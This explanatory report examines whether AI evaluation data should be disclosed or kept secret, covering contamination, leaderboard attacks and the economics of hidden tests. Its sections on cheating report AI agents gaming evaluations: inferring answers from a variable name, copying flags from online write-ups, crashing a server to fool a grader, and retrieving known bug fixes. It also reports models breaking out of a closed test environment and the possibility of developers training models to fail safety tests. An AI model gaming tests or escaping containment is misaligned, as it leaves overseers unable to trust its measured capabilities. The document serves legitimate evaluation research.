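# Mandatory disclosure of AI evaluation data and the case for secret tests

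## What evaluation data is and who might be shown it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A tester gives the model questions or tasks, records what it produces, scores the results and draws a conclusion. Developers use evaluations to help decide whether a model is safe to release, governments use them to track risks, and researchers use them to compare models. Evaluation data is everything that goes into the test or comes out of it. People disagree about how much of this data outsiders should see. Outsiders cannot easily judge a test without knowing its questions, but a developer who knows them can train a model to answer them.

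Suppose a developer wants to release a new model next month, but criminals might use it to break into computers. A tester has written 1,000 test items, each a task in which the model has to find or exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The developer and tester have agreed on a threshold of 400 tasks. If the model completes more than that, the developer must build stronger safeguards before releasing it. The model completes 430, which delays the release. The developer, its customers, a regulator and a few academic security researchers would all like to see the details of the test and its results.

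The example is fictional, but release decisions do depend on tests of this kind. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had a "Critical" level of cyber capability, higher than any of its earlier models had reached. Roughly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The company then delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

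### The layers of evaluation data

A good deal of material lies underneath a figure like 430.

| Layer | In the 1,000-item test |
|---|---|
| Items | The tasks, each with its instructions and the files the model needs |
| Answer keys | A known solution to each task, or a secret string that only a successful attacker could read |
| Scoring rules | The rule for deciding whether an attempt counts, and the method for combining 1,000 results into one figure |
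| Test environment | The simulated computers that the model attacks, and the software through which it acts |
| Transcripts | The full record of each attempt: commands, replies and any visible reasoning |
| Item-level results | A pass or a fail for each task |
| Summary score | 430 out of 1,000 |

The data for a school quiz would be little more than the items, the key and the mark. A cyber test also needs an environment, because the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools instead of answering once. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, gives the model scaffolding, which consists of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes this set-up and a common type of task, the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the agent must find a string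 hidden in a target system. For longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that an attacker must work through in sequence. The environment affects the score. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computation changes the capability that testers measure. Someone who had all 1,000 items but did not know the tools and limits could not reproduce the score of 430.

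Scoring rules matter just as much. ExploitBench, for example, is a public test that OpenAI ran on Astra, containing 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of its safety tests on the model, explains that the model gets five attempts to exploit each vulnerability, given the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes on the target. If any attempt achieves the last of these, the vulnerability scores 1. Otherwise it scores *f*/16, where *f* is the number of different signs the model showed across its attempts. The benchmark score is the average over all 41 vulnerabilities.

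Under this rule, a model that gets halfway into every vulnerability and a model that fully exploits half of them and fails entirely on the rest both score about 50%. Most people would call the latter more dangerous. Item-level results tell the two apart and the summary score does not. (Astra scored 100%, so in its case the question did not arise.)

When answers are free text, a language model may score them. AISI has language models grade answers against rubrics written by domain experts, and it calibrates those graders against human experts' scores. The scoring rules then include the rubric and the grader's instructions, and a fault in either can shift every result.

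Transcripts can expose faults that no other layer of the data would. OpenAI used to run a biology test in which the model saw five candidate proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target. Only one ever did, and the model was not supposed to know that. OpenAI's staff found from the transcripts that some interim versions of the model had inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". The company has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

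### Content and design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into test content and test design. Test content is the items, the answer keys and the scoring rules, including the rule that matches an output to a key and the formula that combines the item scores. Test design is the quality the tester wants to measure, the evidence that the scores reflect it, and an account of how the tester made and chose the items.

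For the 1,000-item test, the design would cover whether a score of 430 measures what the model can do alone or how much it helps a beginner, why these tasks stand in for real attacks, and where the threshold of 400 came from. A tester can publish all of that without publishing any of the tasks. OpenAI did something similar for TroubleshootingBench, a test of whether models can spot mistakes in laboratory work. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves and wrote three questions on each, 156 in all. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. Readers can argue about whether twelve people are enough, or whether the 80th percentile is the right threshold, without having seen a question.

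Truong and colleagues use the distinction to argue that a test's content should be private and its design public. The distinction is useful whether or not one accepts their proposal, although some layers do not fit it neatly. The environment of a cyber test belongs in practice with the content, because it contains the flaw the model must find. Transcripts and scores are products of a particular run, so they are neither content nor design. But a transcript usually repeats the test item word for word, so publishing transcripts usually means publishing the items too.

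### What, to whom and when

A demand for disclosure leaves open which layers of the data the tester shows, who sees them, and when. People often argue about all three questions at once under the name of transparency, and three existing tests show how much that word can cover.

Stanford University runs HELM, a broad evaluation of language models. According to Truong and colleagues, its operators publish almost everything: prompts, model outputs, scoring scripts and known limitations. Anybody can rerun the test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, withholds the face images used in its Face Recognition Vendor Test from participating companies, often even after the evaluation has ended. But it publishes its protocols and detailed reports on error rates, including differences between demographic groups. Outsiders can see how NIST measured and what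 it found, but they have to trust it about the images. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluation services, describes the methods and broad task categories of its SEAL leaderboards but does not publish the datasets or scoring thresholds.

The people behind all three could fairly say they are transparent about the test. In the cyber case, the tester might similarly post the 1,000 tasks online, publish a long report on how it chose them with results by type of attack, or publish a few paragraphs on method beside the number 430.

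Evaluation data may be shown to the public, the developer, a regulator or an auditor. Publication discloses it to everyone and cannot be undone. Disclosure to the developer alone reaches fewer people, but the developer is the party best placed to train on the items. The developer may also receive them even if no one decides to disclose them. Truong and colleagues point out that a tester who reaches a commercial model over the internet has to send the full text of every item to the company's servers, where the company could log it. This is why AISI wants companies to guarantee that they will not keep such logs. Regulators and independent auditors usually have no model to train, and an auditor can inspect the content under a duty of confidentiality, though either might leak it.

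Timing changes what disclosure can achieve. If experts see the items before the test, they can catch errors in time to fix them. If they see them just after, they can check the 430 while the release decision is still open, but the tester may then have to write new items for the next model. Publishing the items after the tester has retired them does little harm to future scores, but it comes long after the release decision. Some disclosure before use is limited to a very small group. Before AISI starts work on a model, it writes up its methods, scoring protocols and the expected form of its results, and has its research directors and outside advisors review them. This preregistration, as AISI calls it, makes it harder to adjust the method to suit the result and does not require AISI to show the items to the public.

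### Reasons for keeping data back

Testers and developers have five main reasons for withholding evaluation data, and these apply to different layers.

The most familiar reason to withhold evaluation data is gaming, which means raising a test score without equally raising the quality the tester wants to measure. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, can have the same effect unintentionally. Many testers therefore prefer a held-out test, whose content they keep from the developers of the models they test. In the cyber example, the developer wants a low score, so it could game the test by training the model to fail or refuse those 1,000 tasks while leaving its general hacking skill intact. AISI has raised the possibility of this kind of manipulation. Gaming is a reason to withhold items, answer keys, exact scoring rules and transcripts. It is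 a much weaker reason to withhold the design or the final score, and it matters less once the items are out of use.

Some evaluation data is dangerous in itself. A worked solution to a cyber task, for example, is a set of instructions for an attack. During an internal test on recently disclosed vulnerabilities, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. The transcripts remain dangerous until those flaws are fixed, even if the test is retired. In such cases, answer keys and transcripts are more sensitive than the questions. The developer may be the party that should see this material, so that it can build safeguards against it.

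Trade secrets can belong to several parties. The developer may not want rivals to learn about an unreleased model, and AISI uses code names for the companies it works with and for each pre-release test. The tester may have spent heavily on writing items and may sell evaluations as a business. Outside suppliers have interests too. For one of its biology tests, OpenAI used unpublished measurements from Velocity Bio, a company that generates laboratory data for drug discovery. These interests are a reason not to show items, environments and transcripts to competitors, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator or auditor who is under a duty of confidentiality.

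Withholding data for privacy protects the people whose information is in it. HELM's operators are generally open, but they withhold some items from its medical version to comply with health data rules and protect patients. OpenAI draws some of its safety tests from difficult conversations users have had with its products. In such cases, items and transcripts may need protection, but scoring rules and scores seldom do. Privacy would hardly matter in the 1,000-item test unless the tester had built its simulated networks from a real company's records.

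National security can justify withholding more evaluation data than any other reason. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, requires US agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A government may want to hide even the design of such a test. AISI notes that working out in detail how an AI system could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors, and anyone who read a full justification of the 1,000 tasks could learn which attacks the government fears most. The government might even keep the number 430 secret if it revealed what a model could do against systems that nobody has yet secured.

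### Who tests models today

Developers do much of the testing themselves, using both public and private tests. For Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI ran four public benchmarks and two internal ones, and had experts try the model on well-defended browsers and operating systems. It also brought in outside testers. The security company Irregular tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, examined biological risks in pre-release versions of the model. Outside testers usually publish a summary of their results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates by difficulty. On one suite of tasks, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard, and none in the top "Elite" class.

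AISI, a government tester, has studied more than 30 advanced systems since 2023. It starts with automated tests that take a few days. If the early results look worrying, it moves on to expert probing and sometimes to experiments with human participants. It releases Inspect, the software in which it writes its tests, for free and publishes many of its findings, but the results it reports by domain cover only some of the tasks in its full suite. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its latest cyber study, states that the simulated company network had no deliberately planted way in and that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

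The American counterpart, a small center in the Commerce Department, has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had still not released it on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers' cooperation with the government is largely voluntary. The June order provides for government access of up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, and it rules out reading the scheme as a mandatory license. External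 auditors are the newest addition, and SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

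## How a published test stops measuring what it should

Developers train large models on text from much of the internet, which may include the items of any published test. This contamination can happen even if only the items are public, but the damage is greater when the answer keys are public too.

### Test items in the training data

One way to check for contamination is to write new questions similar to those in the test and compare scores. GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and by 2024 the best models were scoring above 95% on it. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, which they called GSM1k and kept private. A model that had really learned grade-school mathematics should do equally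 well on both sets.

The comparison only works if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Writers therefore saw three GSM8K problems as a guide and had to write one that took the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. When annotators looked at four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.

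Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, dropped little or not at all. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so its score on the public test overstated a real ability. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was 0.36, so memorization explains only part of the gap.

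The leading models may have avoided the drop because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because a model that can already solve a problem gains nothing from having seen it. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, contamination matters most on tests that are still hard for the model, which are the tests people consult before a release.

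One such test was SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, and passes if its own fix satisfies automatic checks it cannot see. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after engineers had screened 1,699 candidate tasks. The company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

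The first was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the official repair and varied its prompts to draw out details it had not supplied. All three models reproduced the official repair, or exact wording from the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks were affected, so the probe shows that all three models had trained on some of the test, but not how much.

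The other reason was faulty items. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%), which is about 16% of the 500 in the whole test. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the checks required implementation details that a correct repair did not need, and in 18.8% they tested for features that the description never mentioned. The 59.4% does not describe the whole test, because OpenAI picked these tasks for having been failed by models and nobody audited the rest.

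These two problems make each other worse. One task's checks import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description. A model working only from the description will probably fail, but one trained on the real repair may supply the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced a parameter that the checks required. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and at scores this high, some of the rise may have come from exposure to the test.

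*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence. It used 20 public tests and four base models, which are models that have been through the first, largest stage of training but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. The researchers gave each model the questions one at a time, each after a few solved examples, and let it keep writing after each answer. Some models went on to write out other items from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options and the official answer, none of which was in its input. They then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked item marked wrong.

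| Base model | Developer | Leaked items on HumanEval, a coding test | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

Two of the four models lose only 1.5 and 1.3 points, but ERNIE loses 16.6 and falls from first place to last. That loss doesn't measure how much contamination inflated ERNIE's score, because the method also marks leaked items wrong when the model could have solved them unaided. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, drops from 100 to 3.66, which is too low to be a fair measure of its coding ability. The method also misses items that the model learned in a reworded form. Still, the result shows that ERNIE's lead on the public tests is not evidence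 that it is the best of the four.

Scoring rules can also leak. In the same study, the researchers gave Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but does not specify vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden checks enforce. While solving tasks normally, it stated hidden rules like these on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, and a model could guess some of the rules. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports an earlier finding that guessing does not explain well. When testers edited a task to contradict one of its hidden rules, the model kept applying the old rule.

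Developers sometimes report that contamination made little difference to their own scores. *IronLLM* (2026), which presents a small language model for robots and similar devices, reports the effect of removing test items that overlapped with the training data. On most tests the score changed by less than 2.5 points, and on several it rose slightly. Outsiders who study closed models can't run this check because they don't have the training data, so they have to use indirect signs. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess a hidden answer option. All three succeeded much more often on existing public tests than on newly generated items. That suggests memorization, although predictable patterns in the options can also help a model guess.

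### Training on similar tasks

A developer can also raise a score without training on the test's own items. If the test's design and a few sample items are public, the developer can produce thousands of tasks with the same format, subject and difficulty and train on those. Practice on realistic tasks can teach a real skill, so this is gaming only when the improvement is limited to that test.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how far such gains spread in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They first searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. For every problem in MBPP, a test of short programming exercises, they found at least one training example that posed the same task in different words. They found such examples for 76% of the items in a test of harder problems from programming competitions. Standard filters look mainly for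 shared strings of text, and no single filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these reworded copies. Reassuring results from developers who rely on filters are therefore weaker evidence, although the IronLLM team also searched for similar meaning.

The team then trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. It did not improve on a related test, but that test is a weak control because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it from the start. The team also tried a realistic proportion of reworded copies, about 4 in every 10,000 training examples. Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points, in Olmo 3 and in two versions of another model, Qwen. The search had found no copies of MuSR in Olmo's real training data, so the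 experiment shows that such exposure could raise a score, but not that it had raised Olmo's published score.

Testers who publish half of their items and keep the other half secret may not be able to tell when a model has trained on the public half. That training can also raise the score on the secret half, so the tester would see no difference between the two scores.

Changing a test's tasks may reveal the problem. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding test, and alters the requirements or the starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder as well as less familiar, so these drops are weaker evidence than the GSM1k comparison, which included checks on difficulty. The same caution applies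 to a VentureBeat report from May 2026, when DeepSWE was new. Claude Haiku 4.5 had scored 39% on an older coding test but zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat took this as a sign that some models had been benefiting from contaminated tests, but a model can also score zero because the tasks are too hard for it.

### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with internet access may look up the answer if someone, not necessarily the tester, has published an answer key or a worked solution. Removing the test from the training data does not prevent this, and neither does writing the test after the model has finished training.

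The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST center that tests models for the US government, searched its old transcripts for cases of cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who described the work in November 2025, define cheating in an evaluation as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the tester meant to measure and how the test works. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model broke an explicit rule or "understood" that it was doing something wrong, because the score is misleading either way.

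NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that agents on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions, copied the flag from write-ups that competitors had posted online. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 downloaded a newer version of the software that already included the bug fix. CAISI also found that it had left a flag in a configuration file that agents could read.

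Agents succeeded by finding a solution in a small share of transcripts, at least 0.3% for Cybench and 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified. The figure was higher, 4.8%, for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where the agent must exploit a particular flaw in a server. Some agents instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, and the automatic grader accepted that as success. NIST calls this "grader gaming". It requires only a fault in the scoring rules, so it can happen whether or not a test is published, and CAISI's version was partly private.

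Later models look up known solutions far more often. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study published for the AI coding tool company Cursor, Jain examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a less contaminated replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known repair, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project history included in the test environment. When Jain removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and reran the test, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 changed by less than one point.

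The score fell by only 14 points under the stricter conditions, less than readers might expect from the 63% figure. About 55% of all attempts had passed with a retrieved repair, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks itself. The original score was still a poor guide to how well the model would fix a bug that nobody had fixed before. The size of the effect also depended on the prompt, because agents tried to find the answer more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping.

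Cutting off internet access, the obvious remedy, can fail against a capable model. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of a cybersecurity test's closed environment and attacked outside systems. Accounts differ on whether the attack reached an answer key or was aimed at the scoring system.

If the items of a well-known test, or descriptions of them, are public, a model may also recognize the test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

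### How hidden tests leak

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways information about a test's answers can reach a model, and they argue that keeping the test secret prevents only one of them, the copying of test items into training data. A private medical test written from published case reports is compromised from the start if the model has trained on those reports. A question about which gene causes a disease becomes a test of memory once the discovery is in the training data. Practice on similar tasks can also raise a model's score on hidden items, and the model can look up an answer during the test if a solution exists online. Testers can avoid some of these problems by writing original items about unpublished material, at considerable cost.

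Testing exposes even original items, because the company that runs a commercial model can log every prompt. Truong and colleagues contrast this with human exams, where candidates can remember and pass on only a little. The company does not receive the answer key, but its staff or a stronger model could work out many of the answers. A test of an agent reveals more, since the model needs each reply from the environment to choose its next step, and by the end the company has practically the full transcript.

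A tester has to rely on the company's promise not to train on the questions, unless it can run the model on its own machines or use cryptographic methods that hide the questions from the company. Zhang and colleagues had to send their GSM1k problems to several companies. They believed that the companies typically did not train on such data, but in case they were wrong, they kept back a small reserve of finished problems that they never sent to anyone.

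### What repeated scores reveal

Even if a tester keeps the items, the answer key and the transcripts secret and returns only a total score, that score still contains a little information about the key. A participant who can request many scores can combine them to work out the key.

A participant who knows nothing about a subject submits 400 lists of random answers to a secret test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each list should get about 500 right, though scores typically vary by about 16 through luck. The participant throws away the lists that scored below 500. The 200 or so that remain average about 512.6, so each has a 51.26% chance of being right on any given question. The participant then makes a final list from the most common answer to each question among the remaining lists. The most common answer is right about 64% of the time, so the final list scores about 640, although the participant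 has learned nothing about the subject and would score about 500 on a new set of questions.

This attack comes from *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015). The false gain grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of items. In this example, it is roughly 0.23 × √(*k*/*n*). The final list would score about 57% with 100 submissions and scores 64% with 400, so quadrupling the submissions doubles the gain. With 10,000 items instead of 1,000, the 400 submissions would yield only about 54.5%.

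The damage comes from using old scores to construct a new submission. If the participant had only reported the best of the 400 random lists, it would have scored about 547. The error from picking the luckiest of *k* fixed submissions on a test of *n* questions grows very slowly, in proportion to √(log *k*/*n*). If the tester returned item-level results instead of total scores, a single submission would reveal the whole key, because a participant who learns that a yes-or-no answer is wrong also learns the right one.

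This can also happen to honest researchers. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 more in a "holdout" set, reserved for checking results. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. Following a common procedure, the analyst looked for attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in the training data, kept those that also did so in the holdout set, and combined the best 500 to predict the label. When she tested these predictions on the same holdout set, she measured an accuracy of over 63%.

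Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what each check reveals. The analyst submits a claim, such as a model's accuracy, and an algorithm called Thresholdout compares its value on the training data and the holdout set. If the two values are close, the algorithm returns only the training value. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout value plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering and the tester needs fresh data. Keeping every answer within an error *τ* requires a number of holdout items that grows roughly with log(*m*) × √*B*/*τ*², where *m* is the number of questions the analyst asks and *B* is the budget. Because *m* appears only inside a logarithm, the analyst can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them expose a large gap. In the simulation, Thresholdout correctly reported an accuracy close to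 50%.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public competitions, where teams see their scores on a leaderboard. A team receives a new score only if its entry beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. This gives the majority-vote attack little information, since each record makes the next one harder to set. Even with no margin, only six or seven of 400 random lists would be expected to beat all the earlier ones, and the participant would learn little from the rest.

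In the worst case, the Ladder's error grows with (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). Going from 400 submissions to 40,000 multiplies that expression by about 1.2, while the ordinary method's √(*k*/*n*) grows tenfold. However, having ten times as many items cuts the Ladder's worst-case error by a factor of only 2.2, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary method. The Ladder also assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

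A tester could go further and return no score. *Closed-Source Evaluations*, a post on an online forum, proposes that evaluators tell AI companies only that a model has failed, not what it failed. A pass or fail result reveals very little about the test items, but it is also very little help to the developer in fixing the model.

In practice, people seem to exploit repeated scores much less than the mathematics allows. Blum and Hardt examined a competition on the contest website Kaggle in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions. The site scored them on 3,600 items for the public leaderboard and held back 8,400 more for the final ranking. Overfitting would have made the public scores better than the final ones, but among the top 50 entries they were slightly worse, by an amount that chance could explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that many participants use the leaderboard only to check whether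 they have clearly beaten their previous best, which has much the same effect as the Ladder. Similarly, researchers had used GSM8K heavily for about three years when Zhang and colleagues found almost no drop among the leading models.

One contest with about nine submissions per team is weak evidence about a company that could lose weeks of sales if its model crosses a safety threshold. Such a company would want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and the majority-vote attack lowers scores as effectively as it raises them. But an outside tester seldom scores a model hundreds of times. With 30 scores on 1,000 yes-or-no items, the attack would shift the result by about 4 points. The company can also store every prompt from a single run, which is a more serious leak for this kind of test.

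## When hiding the questions improves effort and when it does not

Hiding a test's questions makes its scores harder to inflate, but it also changes how people prepare. Students who know the syllabus but not the exam questions may study the whole syllabus instead of only what will be tested, or they may give up. Economists have worked out when each response is likely, and some of their results apply to AI developers.

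### Secret and announced topics

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams to speed limits. Suppose the police can watch only a tenth of the roads. If they keep the locations secret, drivers may slow down everywhere, or they may decide that the risk of a fine is too small to matter. If the police announce the locations, drivers slow down only there.

In a simplified classroom version, a course has 100 topics and the exam covers 10 of them. A student earns one point for each tested topic she has mastered.

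| Cost of learning one topic | Topics studied for a secret test | Topics studied for an announced test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 |

When the test is secret, each topic has a one in ten chance of coming up, so learning it earns 0.1 on average. That justifies effort valued at 0.05 but not at 0.5. When the examiner announces the topics, learning any of the 10 on the test earns 1 for certain, and learning any of the other 90 earns nothing.

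Keeping the questions secret therefore produces more learning when the cost of learning a topic is below 0.1, and announcing them produces more when it is between 0.1 and 1. The examiner can change the 0.1 threshold. At a cost of 0.5, for example, a secret test would get students to learn everything if it covered more than 50 topics or if the reward for each were more than 5. Lazear thus finds that the best rule depends on the costs of both learning and monitoring, and that examiners should announce the exact requirements to people with high learning costs.

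A large AI company that could lose weeks of sales by failing a test has a strong incentive to prepare, which favors secrecy. A small developer, or one whose safety measures would make its model much less useful, is more like the student with high costs. Developers may also ask for disclosure when it would reduce their effort. Even at a cost of 0.05, the student prefers the announced test because it leaves her with 9.5 after costs instead of 5.

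### Hiding how much each part counts

A tester can also publish what it measures but hide how much each measure counts. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) describe how U.S. News published the weights in its ranking of American law schools. Some schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students, which raised their median entrance scores, or by creating jobs for their own graduates. The idea that secrecy could prevent such behavior dates back to at least 1830, when the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study a whole field if they did not know which part the examiners would test.

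In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks. One is easier for the worker, but only the worker knows which. If both tasks pay the same, the worker does only the easier one. The employer can't fix this by paying more for the harder task, because it doesn't know which one that is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help either, because workers would choose the one that overpays them for their easy task.

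The employer can instead announce that it will toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task to pay more for. A worker who dislikes risk enough will then put some effort into both tasks as insurance. In the simplest case, where the losing task pays nothing, the difference in effort between the two tasks is ln *λ*/(*rβ*), where *λ* is the difficulty of the harder task relative to the easier one, *β* is the rate of pay, and *r* measures how much the worker dislikes risk. Suppose one task is 20% harder than the other and *β* is 1. A worker with an *r* of 4 puts about 55% of the effort into the easier task, and one with an *r* of 1 puts in about 71%. A worker with an *r* below about 0.4 ignores the harder task, because the two tasks pay the same on average.

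Ederer and colleagues show that the coin toss can beat an announced contract only if three conditions hold:

- The worker knows something about the costs that the employer does not.
- The worker is sufficiently averse to risk.
- The employer has a strong enough need for both tasks.

Even then, the coin toss may be the worse choice for the employer, because the employer has to pay the worker extra for bearing the risk. It does best when the tasks are almost equally hard for the worker, or when the worker is very averse to risk and the employer can measure performance accurately. These results cover only contracts in which pay rises in proportion to measured performance.

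Two of the conditions fit AI developers well. Developers know better than testers which problems in their own models are easy to fix, and the public needs protection from several dangers at once. Their attitude to risk is much less clear. A company with a profitable model ready for release may be cautious. But a company has little to lose by gambling if it expects to fail, or if it is far behind on a leaderboard where only first place brings customers. Developers also receive no wage to compensate them for an unpredictable test, and while testing is voluntary, those that dislike the risk can decline to take part.

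### Hiding the rule from the people it judges

Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification. For example, a bank uses a rule to approve loans, and applicants change how they look on paper to pass. They might open several credit cards, which does not make them more likely to repay.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows how chance can discourage faking. Suppose half of a bank's applicants are qualified, and an unqualified applicant can fake the right paperwork at a cost of 0.5, where approval is worth 1. If the bank approves everyone with the paperwork, all the unqualified applicants fake it and the bank is right only 50% of the time. If the bank also approves a random half of the people without the paperwork, faking raises an applicant's chance of approval by only 0.5, which is worth no more than it costs,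 so nobody fakes and the bank is right 75% of the time.

A safety tester could hardly pass half of all dangerous models at random. Truong and colleagues suggest a more practical version: hiding and changing the questions, so that the same model might score differently on different occasions. In both versions, the judge has to keep its word. Once nobody is faking, the bank would do better to refuse everyone without the paperwork, and applicants who expect that will start faking again. A tester that promises to draw its questions at random could also be tempted to choose them, and outsiders can't tell if the draw is secret.

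Secrecy can also hurt the judge. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, consider a bank that expects some gaming and so sets the bar high enough that even qualified applicants have to make an effort to clear it. They know what to do if the bar is public, but if it is hidden they have to guess from the results of people they know. Some then make the wrong changes or none at all, and the bank rejects applicants it would have wanted to accept.

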